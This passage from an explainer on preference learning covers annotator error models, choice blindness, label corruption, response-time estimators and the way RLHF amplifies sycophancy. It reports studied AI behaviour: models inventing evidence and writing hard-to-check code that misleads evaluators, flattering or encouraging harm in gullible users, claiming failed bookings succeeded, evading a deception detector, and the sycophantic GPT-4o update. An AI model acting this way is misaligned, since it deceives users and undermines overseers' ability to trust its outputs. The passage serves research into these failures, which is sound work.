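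A learner with a different model of error would draw the opposite conclusion from the same votes. In the drift-diffusion model, hurried annotators (a = 0.5) pick the sound reply 28.7% of the time in two different cases. In the first, they start neutral and the evidence favours the flattering reply (v = -0.91). In the second, the compliment starts them closer to the flattering reply (z = -0.3), but the evidence favours the sound one (v = 0.5). Collecting more one-minute votes on this pair cannot show which explanation is correct.

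### Why behaviour cannot separate values from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this problem. They model a person as a reward function, which is what she wants, and a planner, which is everything that turns her wants into actions, including her biases and lapses. They assume the learner knows exactly what she would do in every possible situation. An explanation pairs a planner with a reward function, and it is compatible with her behaviour if applying the planner to the reward function produces exactly that behaviour.

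Every reward function is part of some explanation that fits the evidence, because a planner could ignore what the person wants and output what she does. The evidence therefore rules out no reward function. Whatever the system does for her, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Scientists usually choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Applied to an annotator, their comparison looks like this:

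| What she wants | How she chooses | Length of the program |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly what she picks, every time | Perfectly | Near the minimum |
| The opposite of what she picks, every time | As badly as possible | Near the minimum |
| Nothing | By fixed habit | Near the minimum |
| Sound advice that respects the father | Sensibly, but praise sways her when she is hurried | Longer |
| The reverse of sound advice | With every tendency in the previous row reversed | About the same as the previous row |

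Any explanation compatible with her behaviour must generate it, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that does. The first three explanations need only that shortest program and a few extra lines. The sensible explanation needs much more because it has to specify each bias, such as how strongly an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay and why the shift is larger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation in the last row reverses both the wants and the planner, and the two reversals cancel. We therefore cannot use simplicity to tell even whether she wants something or its opposite.

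The claim that the sensible explanation is longer is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that people's judgements about what counts as irrational vary between cultures, and even with the order of questions, so those judgements contain information that the behaviour does not. The rest of the argument depends on using a programming language that can briefly express steps such as "reverse the sign", as ordinary languages can.

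### Assumptions and evidence that could settle it

People infer what others want every day and often reach the same answer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what someone is likely to want and what counts as a mistake. A learning system cannot get these assumptions from observation alone, so a developer has to build them in.

Mild assumptions are enough to rule out the strangest explanations. Hardly anyone would dispute, for example, that people do not consistently choose the reverse of what they want. The theorem matters more when both explanations are ordinary. The annotator who picked reply B may value warmth in advice about an ageing parent or may merely have been swayed by it, and a general assumption that people are sensible does not reveal which. Armstrong and Mindermann point out the same difficulty in advertising, where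 a system that shows someone a manipulative advert may infer from her purchase that she likes the product.

The slower test proposed earlier for the care replies also depends on the normative assumption that a verdict given after hearing both sides should take precedence over one given in a minute. Without that assumption, a change of mind is just more behaviour to explain.

Another response is to learn people's biases from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested this by training a system to imitate how a person plans and infer what she wants. Learning how she plans could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the trainable planner was only an approximation, and using it lost far more accuracy than learning the bias gained. The researchers recommended combining flexible learning with what is already known about human biases.

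Evidence about how a person reached her decision could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and choosing to call. She might want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she might want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that he will probably win. The call alone doesn't show which of these opposite wants she has. Someone who could read the procedure in her head could tell, provided they knew what its symbols stood for. The closest a developer can come to this is asking an annotator to explain her choice.

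### What annotators' explanations reveal

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online workers to compare 20 pairs of short AI replies each. After some of the choices, participants saw their chosen reply on a new page and were asked to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the rejected reply instead, labelled as the one they had selected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed, and 39 of the 50 people never objected. One person who had chosen an explanation of how Lucifer came to be linked with the planet Venus then praised the accuracy of the swapped reply, which said that Lucifer was a planet.

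Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and failed to notice 87% of the swaps. Wu also used language models to sort the explanations by content, then checked the results by hand. In 21% of the swaps, the explanation drew on the reply the person had rejected. In 34.5% it drew on the reply they had actually chosen, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match to either.

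Wu made the swap after each person chose and did not change the recorded choice. The 91% is therefore not an error rate for training labels, and it does not show that people chose without a reason or had no preference. Someone can choose carefully between two unfamiliar texts and then forget which one she picked, especially when the page shows only one of them. The explanations that matched the original choice suggest that many people had reasons. Some people may have noticed a swap without objecting, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation at some point. Wu would have had to repeat the comparisons to find out whether the choices were stable.

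The experiment shows that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of a preference, because people also explained preferences they had never expressed. Participants' agreement with the dataset's existing labels is better evidence about the choices themselves. They agreed only 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

Language models are not an easy substitute for human raters. Wu had 15 of them choose a reply and then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. When DeepSeek-R1's first answer contained only its choice and no reasoning, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu instead openly pressed the models, telling them that the other reply was much better and asking them to reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time.

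### How wrong labels affect a reward model

Wu also tested how wrong labels affect a reward model, using HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Wu swapped the winner and loser in a random share of the dataset's 160,800 training pairs and trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Wu left the test set's labels unchanged. Accuracy was the share of test pairs in which a model gave the preferred reply the higher score, and the margin was the average difference between the two scores.

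Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30% lowered it by 4.5. The margin shrank much faster, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen little sign of the problem. The margin halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one.

Suppose one reply beats another in 73% of comparisons, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a score gap of about 1. If 30% of the labels flip at random, the reply wins only 59%, and the gap falls to 0.37. It is still ahead, so the reward model's accuracy need not change, but the model now scores a clear preference as a slight one.

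The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Wu swapped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the smallest margins (close pairs) or those with the largest (clear pairs). Swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping the clear pairs left it largely intact. The smaller model disagreed with a model trained on the original labels on 40% of test pairs after the close swaps and 23% after the clear ones. Wu's explanation is that close comparisons contribute disproportionately to what a reward model learns.

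Wu argues that close comparisons are also the most prone to choice blindness, but the evidence for this comes from the language models, not the human participants. The drift-diffusion model gives a better reason for concern, because people make more mistakes when v is small, and even more when they are hurried. Hurried annotation may therefore concentrate errors in close comparisons, where they do the most damage.

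Wu then used each reward model to pick the highest-scoring of up to 64 candidate replies, and judged the picks with the model trained on the original labels. With half the training labels swapped, picking by score was no better than picking at random, yet the scores of the chosen replies rose steadily as the number of candidates grew. Statistical tests could detect even 10% corruption, but they required several trained models or a clean one for comparison, which developers rarely have.

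These models were small, and the swaps within each group of pairs did not follow any human bias. Annotators' weakness for flattery would be harder to catch, because developers usually test a reward model on verdicts from the same pool of annotators. The test labels would contain the same error, so a model that had learned it would score well.

### Influences that the data leaves out

Much of what shapes a verdict never reaches the reward model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context. It includes who the annotator is, how she understood the instructions and any irrationality in her choice. They proved that, with enough comparisons spread evenly over the possible pairs, a standard reward model ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by its average share of the votes against the alternatives.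 With only two replies, the one the majority prefers ranks first, however strongly the minority prefers the other.

Suppose 29 of 100 annotators notice that reply B dismissed home help without giving a reason, and they prefer reply A by 5 points. The other 71 miss this and prefer B by 1 point. A's average value is 0.74 points higher, but B wins the vote. The votes would be the same if the 71 preferred B by 5 points and the 29 preferred A by only 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, even unlimited comparisons cannot recover the ranking by average value.

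Under mild conditions, the ranking is correct if the hidden context disturbs the value of every reply independently and in the same way, which is a precise version of random error. A compliment that appears in only one of two replies violates this assumption.

Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each reply instead of a single number. They tested it on HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but did not tell the model which criterion applied to each comparison. The text of the replies accounted for 53% of the estimated variation in scores, compared with 89% for a model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons and 77% for one trained only on the harmlessness comparisons. The lower share for the combined data showed that something outside the text was affecting the verdicts.

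The spread of predicted scores can also make a system more cautious. The researchers scored each reply near the bottom of its predicted range, so a reply did well only if it was acceptable under nearly every hidden influence. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the best cautious version. The cautious version was slightly less accurate at predicting which reply people found more helpful (66% versus 68%).

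A wide spread in verdicts on the care replies would show the developer that annotators were divided, but not which group had judged well. If the compliment swayed everyone equally, there would be no disagreement to detect.

### What response times add

A platform can easily record how long each choice takes. In the drift-diffusion model, a strong preference makes the tally of evidence reach a boundary sooner, so people choose both more consistently and faster. Once nearly everyone agrees, choices alone no longer show how strong the preference is, but decision times still do. An unhurried annotator (a = 2) picks the better reply more than 99.9% of the time whether her preference strength v is 2 or 4, but her average decision time is 1 unit when v is 2 and 0.5 when v is 4.

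*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) turns this into a simple estimator. Count a choice of reply A as +1 and a choice of reply B as -1. Then

average choice / average decision time = v/a

An estimator that combines people's choices with their response times gives the strength of a preference divided by the amount of evidence people demand before choosing. In simulations based on three datasets of human decisions, a system that used this estimator identified the best option more reliably in the same total time than one that used choices alone. The gain came from choices where preferences were strong, and response times added little when the options were close.

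The estimator needs an average time for each pair, but in most training data a pair gets only one verdict. Sawarni and colleagues therefore make rough estimates of the rewards and expected times, then fit the rewards again with a formula in which small errors in the rough estimates almost cancel. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, they prove that the error of a choice-only method grows exponentially as preferences get stronger, while the error of their method grows far more slowly. Their method also did better than choices alone in tests with preferences between images.

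Raw response times are hard to compare, because some people work faster than others and some texts take longer to read. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within similar groups, such as one annotator's verdicts. It ranks that annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to score two replies further apart when she chose between them quickly. The method matched a standard reward model with 61% to 83% of the data, but the response times in that test were simulated. The paper's language-model experiment used agreement between annotators instead of response times.

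Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, wanted a model to infer a new person's values from a few examples of her choices, without retraining. They proved that this can fail even with unlimited choices, and that adding response times solves the problem. The proof of failure covers a simplified one-layer model that can decode choices only in a single linear step. Under the same assumptions about how people choose, ordinary logistic regression would recover her values from enough varied choices, so the failure comes from the model's design rather than a lack of information in the choices.

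### When speed means something else

These methods treat a fast choice as a sign of a strong preference, but people also choose fast because they are in a hurry or because something has already won them over. The estimator gives the following results for the care replies if the evidence favours the sound reply equally in every row (v = 0.5):

| Condition | Share picking the sound reply | Average decision time | Gap inferred from choices | Strength inferred from choices and times |
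|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried, no compliment | 0.88 | 3.05 | 2.0 for the sound reply | 0.25 for the sound reply |
| Hurried, no compliment | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.5 for the sound reply | 1.0 for the sound reply |
| Unhurried, compliment | 0.83 | 3.26 | 1.6 for the sound reply | 0.20 for the sound reply |
| Hurried, compliment | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.91 for the flattering reply | 2.46 for the flattering reply |

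Without the compliment, hurry makes the same preference look four times weaker to a learner that uses only choices, and four times stronger to one that also uses response times. Multiplying the last two columns cancels the two distortions, giving 0.5 in both rows, which is 2v² whatever the boundary. A strict deadline can prevent this correction, because if everyone answers when time runs out, all the response times are the same.

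With both hurry and the compliment, the estimated preference is the strongest in the table, but it favors the wrong reply. Ranking each annotator's choices by speed would not help, because those decided by flattery would be among her fastest and would count as her firmest preferences.

The times give some evidence of the head start. In the hurried condition with the compliment, annotators who pick the flattering reply take 0.12 units on average, while those who pick the sound one take 0.31. The two averages would be equal if everyone had started neutral. A system that also estimated the starting point could use this difference, but the estimator above assumes a neutral start.

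A misleading argument leaves no such clue. If the comparison of falls at home and in care homes changes v to -0.3, the annotator makes the same choices, at the same speeds, as someone who would still prefer reply B by that amount after reflection. To tell the two people apart, a learner needs to know what the annotator believed about the reply.

### Modelling what the overseer believed

In an early experiment in learning from human feedback, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but it sometimes only hovered between the ball and the camera. People watching the video thought it had succeeded and approved. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating such approval as a verdict on what the overseer believed had happened. If she believed the hand had grasped the ball, her approval is evidence that she values grasping,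 and the system should learn to grasp.

In their theory, a person values an output by its features. Each feature has a worth to her, and the output's value is the sum of those worths, weighted by how strongly each feature is present. Her verdict uses the same worths but the features she believes are present. Suppose soundness is worth 2 points to an annotator and praise is worth 1:

| Reply | Actual features | Actual value | Features she believes it has | Her verdict |
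|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sound | 2 | Sound | 2 |
| B | Praise | 1 | Sound, praise | 3 |

A learning system that fits her verdicts to the replies' actual features assigns praise a value of 3 and soundness a value of 2. A system that is also given her beliefs about the replies can infer from reply A that soundness is worth 2, and then from reply B that praise adds 1. When it applies these values to the replies' actual features, it ranks A above B.

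This is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said a learner needs. It attributes the error to the annotator's beliefs and holds her values fixed, so it suits cases where persuasion has changed what she believes, but not cases where it has changed what she values. It also requires the learner to know which features matter to her, which ones each reply has and which ones she thinks it has. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal representations of large AI models might be a good enough substitute for this knowledge, but they have not tested this. Their main theory also assumes that people can score outputs exactly, whereas most annotators only choose between them.

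A learning system may remain uncertain about a rater's values even if it models her beliefs perfectly. Suppose praise always convinces her that advice is sound, and she thinks all advice without praise is unsound. The system can then infer from her verdicts only that praise and soundness are worth 3 points together. Praise might account for all of those points or none of them. To separate the two, the system needs her verdict on at least one reply that she believes has one feature without the other, such as a reply that praises her but has a flaw she has noticed.

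## How training comes to favour what persuades

When raters were short of time, the compliment in reply B led to a reward model that scored that reply 0.91 points above the sound one, although the evidence favoured the sound one. Training can turn a modest scoring error like this into a large error in behaviour.

### How a small error grows

Suppose that before training, the policy gives flattering, unsound advice in 10% of its answers to questions like the daughter's and sound advice in the rest. The reward model scores all the unsound advice 0.91 higher. If p is the share of unsound advice after training, then the ideal policy has the p that maximises

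0.91p - τ × [p ln(p/0.1) + (1 - p) ln((1 - p)/0.9)]

This is the training objective described earlier, reward minus τ times the divergence from the starting policy. The best p is the point where a slightly larger share would cost as much as it earned, which is where

p/(1 - p) = (0.1/0.9) × exp(0.91/τ)

As before, each output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/τ). Training therefore multiplies the odds of unsound advice by exp(0.91/τ), which is about 2.5 when τ is 1 and about 38 when τ is 0.25.

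| Share of unsound advice at the start | After training, τ = 1 | After training, τ = 0.5 | After training, τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 6% | 28% |
| 10% | 22% | 41% | 81% |
| 50% | 71% | 86% | 97% |

When τ is 1 and the policy starts by giving both kinds of advice equally often, it ends up flattering people 71% of the time, which is how often the hurried annotators chose the flattering reply. With a smaller τ, the policy flatters people more often than the annotators chose flattery.

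The same process improves the policy when the reward model scores the sound reply higher. Without the compliment, hurried annotators produced a score gap of 0.5 in favour of the sound reply. With that gap and τ at 0.25, training would cut unsound advice from 10% to 1.5%.

Training makes high-scoring replies more likely, and flattering replies happen to score highly. This does not require the policy to intend to deceive anyone, since the formula contains no term for the annotator's beliefs or for a plan to mislead her.

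### Which flattery survives

Real replies of the same kind do not all get the same score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases sycophancy in this more general case. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief that the user's message reveals. For any unwanted kind of reply that makes up a share p of the starting policy's output, the ideal policy changes that share by

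p(1 - p) × (M_unwanted - M_other)/M_all

The three M values are the averages of exp(r/τ) over the starting policy's unwanted replies, its other replies and all its replies. In the care example, with τ at 0.25, the share of unwanted replies rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × (38.1 - 1)/4.71, or 0.71, from 10% to 81%.

The factor p(1 - p) offers some protection. If the starting policy almost always gives the right answer, whatever the user believes, training has almost no sycophantic replies to reinforce. But when τ is small, the starting share of sycophantic replies has to be very close to zero, since the table above shows that even a 1% share can grow to 28%.

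When τ is large, the policy stays close to its start, and whether sycophantic replies become more common depends on whether they score higher on average than other replies. When τ is small, a few very high-scoring replies can matter more than the average. Suppose that all sound advice scores 0. A tenth of the flattering replies are polished enough to win annotators over and score 1, while the rest are clumsy enough for annotators to see through and score -1. Flattery then scores 0.8 points lower on average than sound advice, and when τ is 1, training reduces it from 10% of replies to 6%. When τ is 0.25, flattery rises to 38% of replies, and nearly all of it is the polished kind. A developer who tried mild training first would conclude that the reward model discouraged flattery, even though stronger training would increase it.

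Flattery can also become more common without further training when a system sends the highest-scoring of several candidate replies, as in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. If 10% of the replies it generates are flattering and every flattering reply outscores every sound one, the system sends a flattering reply 34% of the time when it chooses from four candidates and 81% of the time when it chooses from 16. The size of the gap in scores makes no difference, because the system picks the top-ranked reply however small its lead.

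In computer experiments with a range of models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement above correction, and that this shifted the policies' behaviour in every configuration they considered.

### Where flattery enters a model

A reward model can learn to favour agreement only if people's verdicts favour it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of HH-RLHF, the dataset that Wu later corrupted, which found that whether a reply matched the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one. The paper also describes evidence that models reliably become more sycophantic when users simply state their opinion, while claiming to be an expert hardly matters. The daughter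 would therefore only have to mention that she is leaning towards a care home to make the model more likely to agree with her.

Even so, most flattery may not come from preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three families of models, SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. One measure was regressive sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer under pressure from the user. Preference training reduced it in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, but in OLMo 3 it rose by 3.3 percentage points, from about 60%. All three families still ended up more sycophantic on this measure than their base models.

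Other kinds of sycophancy appeared at different stages. Emotional validation and reluctance to give direct advice rose sharply in every model family during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example answers. The base models already tended to accept the assumptions in a user's question. Preference training added little or nothing to any of these. Language models did the scoring, and some of the base models' replies were malformed, which makes comparisons with the earliest stage less reliable.

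These results are compatible with the formula, which predicts that flattery will fall if the reward model scores correction higher, but they count against the common assumption that preference training always increases flattery. Human approval could still be an earlier source of flattery, because it can also shape the example answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's example answers come from people or existing models. If developers take examples from a model that has already learned to please annotators, a new model can pick up the habit before anyone compares its replies.

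### Whether training makes wrong answers more convincing

Sycophancy metrics measure how often a model agrees with people, but not whether people believe the model. Wen and colleagues tested whether they do by having people judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF. One test used the programming task described earlier, in which people had ten minutes to judge each program and the model was rewarded for passing two simple tests.

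The other task used questions from the QuALITY reading test, with the choices reduced to the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose an answer and wrote an argument for it. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The researchers had already dropped ten recruits, mainly for low accuracy, some of whom had agreed blindly with the model.

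The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model learned from people who had judged arguments about such questions with no time limit, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots. For each version of the experiment, evaluators judged outputs on 250 questions without knowing whether they came from the model before or after training.

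| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judges with no time limit | +6.0 | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena users | +9.4 | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

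The outputs were hardly more correct after training. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as right. The researchers calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in this rate reflects more convincing wrong answers rather than a different mix of questions.

Carelessness does not explain the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it. The result was not due to a few gullible people either, since the error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the version of the experiment.

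The evaluators' comments show how training changed the models. Both the original and the trained reading models invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more relevant and believable. In one case it made up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. It also stuck to one answer, whereas the original model sometimes argued for both. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on running tests. Its faulty programs often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the original model's faulty programs typically failed the first. In one example, only the trained model's program got through the evaluator's checks, although it passed just 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original's passed 58.3%.

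The team also trained models directly on correctness and had people judge their outputs on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flaws in the reward caused most of the effect. On the reading task, however, part of the difference arose because this training did not improve the models' arguments, so evaluators often found them unconvincing and said they were unsure.

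Developers may not be able to catch such outputs by examining the model's internal activity. The researchers tried this by adapting a detector that had almost perfectly identified faulty programs written by a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code. On their own model, the detector did little better than guessing.

The experiment does not show that hurried feedback caused any of this. All the evaluators were under time pressure, both before and after training, so the researchers never compared hurried verdicts with unhurried ones. One of the reading rewards came from the verdicts of people with no time limit, and the programming reward did not come from human verdicts at all. Only the Chatbot Arena reward came from ordinary users, who often spend very little time on a comparison. The false positive rate rose about as much with that reward (23.5 points) as with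 the one from untimed judges (24.1 points). The findings show that training a model on a flawed reward can make it mislead hurried people, whatever produced the flaw.

### Problems with the reading experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports serious problems that Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in this work's code when they set out to build on it. During training, the code cut the input to the reading model to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of an average story. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to settle the question. Neither reward model saw the story while scoring answers. The policy therefore usually had no way to find the right answer and the reward model had no way to recognise one, which left training to improve how plausible the arguments sounded.

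When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then used a newer model, Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed close to 50%, the level expected from guessing.

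According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that these limits were part of the design, because people who evaluate AI outputs also work with limited information. This is a reasonable defence of the reward model, which resembles an annotator with no time to read the story. It works less well for the policy, because a developer would not normally hide the relevant text from the system that has to answer the question. The original researchers also did not mention in their paper that they had done this.

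The critics' evidence has gaps too. They retrained only the version that used the Chatbot Arena reward, and no people judged the new model's arguments, so nobody knows whether its remaining wrong answers had become more convincing. They attribute the original pattern, in which reward rose and accuracy fell, entirely to the missing text. But when they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and the pattern did not return, so the newer model or the different prompts must have made some difference. Their definition is also narrow, because it excludes a model that earns more and more reward but still does no better than chance.

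Neither team paired a policy that was given the whole story with a reward model that was not. This combination would come closest to a hurried annotator judging a well-informed system. The policy could earn reward either by finding the right answer or by arguing well for a wrong one, and the experiment would show how much training favoured each.

This criticism applies less strongly to the programming results, but it still applies. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But most descriptions were complete, and the critics did not repeat the training. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They question how strong that incentive is in ordinary training on annotators' verdicts, as opposed to training on users'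 ratings.

### Learning whom to flatter

When developers train a system on users' ratings, it can learn from information about the person who will rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used language models to play the users and rate replies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already had safety training. The researchers trained this model on the good and bad ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

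| Setting | What tended to earn a good rating | What the trained model did |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with a therapy-style chatbot | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do | Encouraged drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | Claimed success, or cast doubt on whether the user should travel |
| Advice on a risky decision | The user going ahead and having a good experience | Left out the drawbacks |
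| Questions about politics | Agreement with the user | Agreed with even extreme views |

The model started out almost entirely well behaved in most settings, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers saw the same pattern in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues had most users give sensible ratings and only a few reward harmful encouragement. The background information for these few implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they were just 2% of users, the trained model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and behaved properly with everyone else. The same thing happened when their background information differed in other ways that did not imply gullibility.

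The optimisation formula explains why a policy can learn to flatter even if only a small minority of users reward it. The formula applies separately to each prompt, and a prompt can contain clues about the user. Suppose flattery scores 0.91 higher with 2% of users and 0.91 lower with the rest, and the policy initially flatters everyone 10% of the time. With τ at 0.25, a policy that cannot distinguish the two groups will flatter almost nobody. A policy that can distinguish them will flatter the 2% in 81% of its replies to them, and the others in 0.3%. Averaged over all users, flattery falls from 10% to 1.9%, so a developer who looked only at the average would see a large improvement.

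Standard tests also missed the problem. The models trained on harmful ratings often scored no worse than the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxic language. When only 2% of users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful responses, the trained and original models' scores did not differ.

The researchers tried two ways of preventing the behaviour. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, did little to reduce the harm but improved the models' test scores. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the model trained on filtered data stopped lying about bookings and learned a subtler way to avoid bad ratings, talking users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

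Some models also wrote out their reasoning before replying, although they had not done so during training. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when little in the conversation supported that claim. This text may not reflect the process that produced the reply, so it is weak evidence that the models intended to manipulate users. But it suggests that developers cannot rely on a model's stated reasons to reveal what it learned in training.

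The experiment used simulated users, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harmful replies. The results therefore show what training does if such people exist, but not how many there are or how strongly they would respond. The researchers call the setting with risky decisions unrealistic. They did not test real users, partly because encouraging people to harm themselves would be unethical.

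They also point out that paid annotators are harder to target. The system usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge a reply, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general. This gives some protection against it learning to exploit unusually gullible annotators, but none against it exploiting a weakness that most annotators share, such as the liking for compliments in the care example.

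### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, a similar problem affected ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was behaving badly and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

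The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies, so the new reward probably made the problem worse.

Illustrative numbers show how a modest change in the mix of rewards could do this. Suppose a flattering reply gets 1 point less than a sound one from the main signal and 1.5 points more from user ratings. If the main signal has 70% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the flattering reply scores 0.25 lower overall. If each has half the weight, it scores 0.25 higher. If τ is 0.25 and 10% of replies are initially flattering, the first mix cuts that share to 4% and the second raises it to 23%.

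The company's checks before release did not stop the update. The new model's results on standard tests looked good, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly" off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results. No test in the release process measured sycophancy specifically. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so a model that had learned to win those ratings was likely to do well in it.

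This is the strongest evidence that the problem can arise outside the laboratory, but it does not isolate the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without the new reward. It also suggested that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Later ratings could help, because a daughter who liked reply B when she read it may think less of it once she learns that her father could have managed at home with some help. But her later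 rating will correct the earlier one only if her conversations with the system have not changed what she wants in the meantime.

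## When the system changes what people want

Suppose the daughter talks to a chatbot about her father most evenings for six months. At the start, she believes that a competent adult should decide where he lives. The chatbot is warm, takes her side and often mentions how tired she must be. By the end, she believes that her own peace of mind should settle the question, and she rates reply B highly because it promises relief. She now has a persuaded preference, which is one that she reports sincerely but that influence has changed. Her rating accurately reflects what she now wants, so if something went wrong, it was in how she came to want it.

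Giving a rater a fact she was missing can help show whether a chatbot changed her preferences or only her judgement. Suppose she learns that changing her father's medicines might stop his falls. If she then withdraws her rating, the chatbot had misled her about which reply served her aims. If she keeps it because she mainly wants the matter closed, her aims have changed.

The slower test proposed earlier would not detect this, because she would choose reply B every time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that values can drift or transform, so a developer may be wrong to assume that she is only discovering fixed preferences.

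### Whether AI use changes values for long

When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up a median of ten months later, most of the effect of one AI conversation on political opinions had faded. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, looked for a lasting effect on moral judgement. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various events were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who has performed poorly.

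Participants then discussed four events with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to lower ratings above five and raise ratings below five. They discussed four others with a control chatbot that avoided moral questions. Forty-seven people returned 14 to 16 days later.

| Direction of the chatbot's influence | Average rating before | Straight after | 14 to 16 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
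| Stricter (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| None, control chatbot (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

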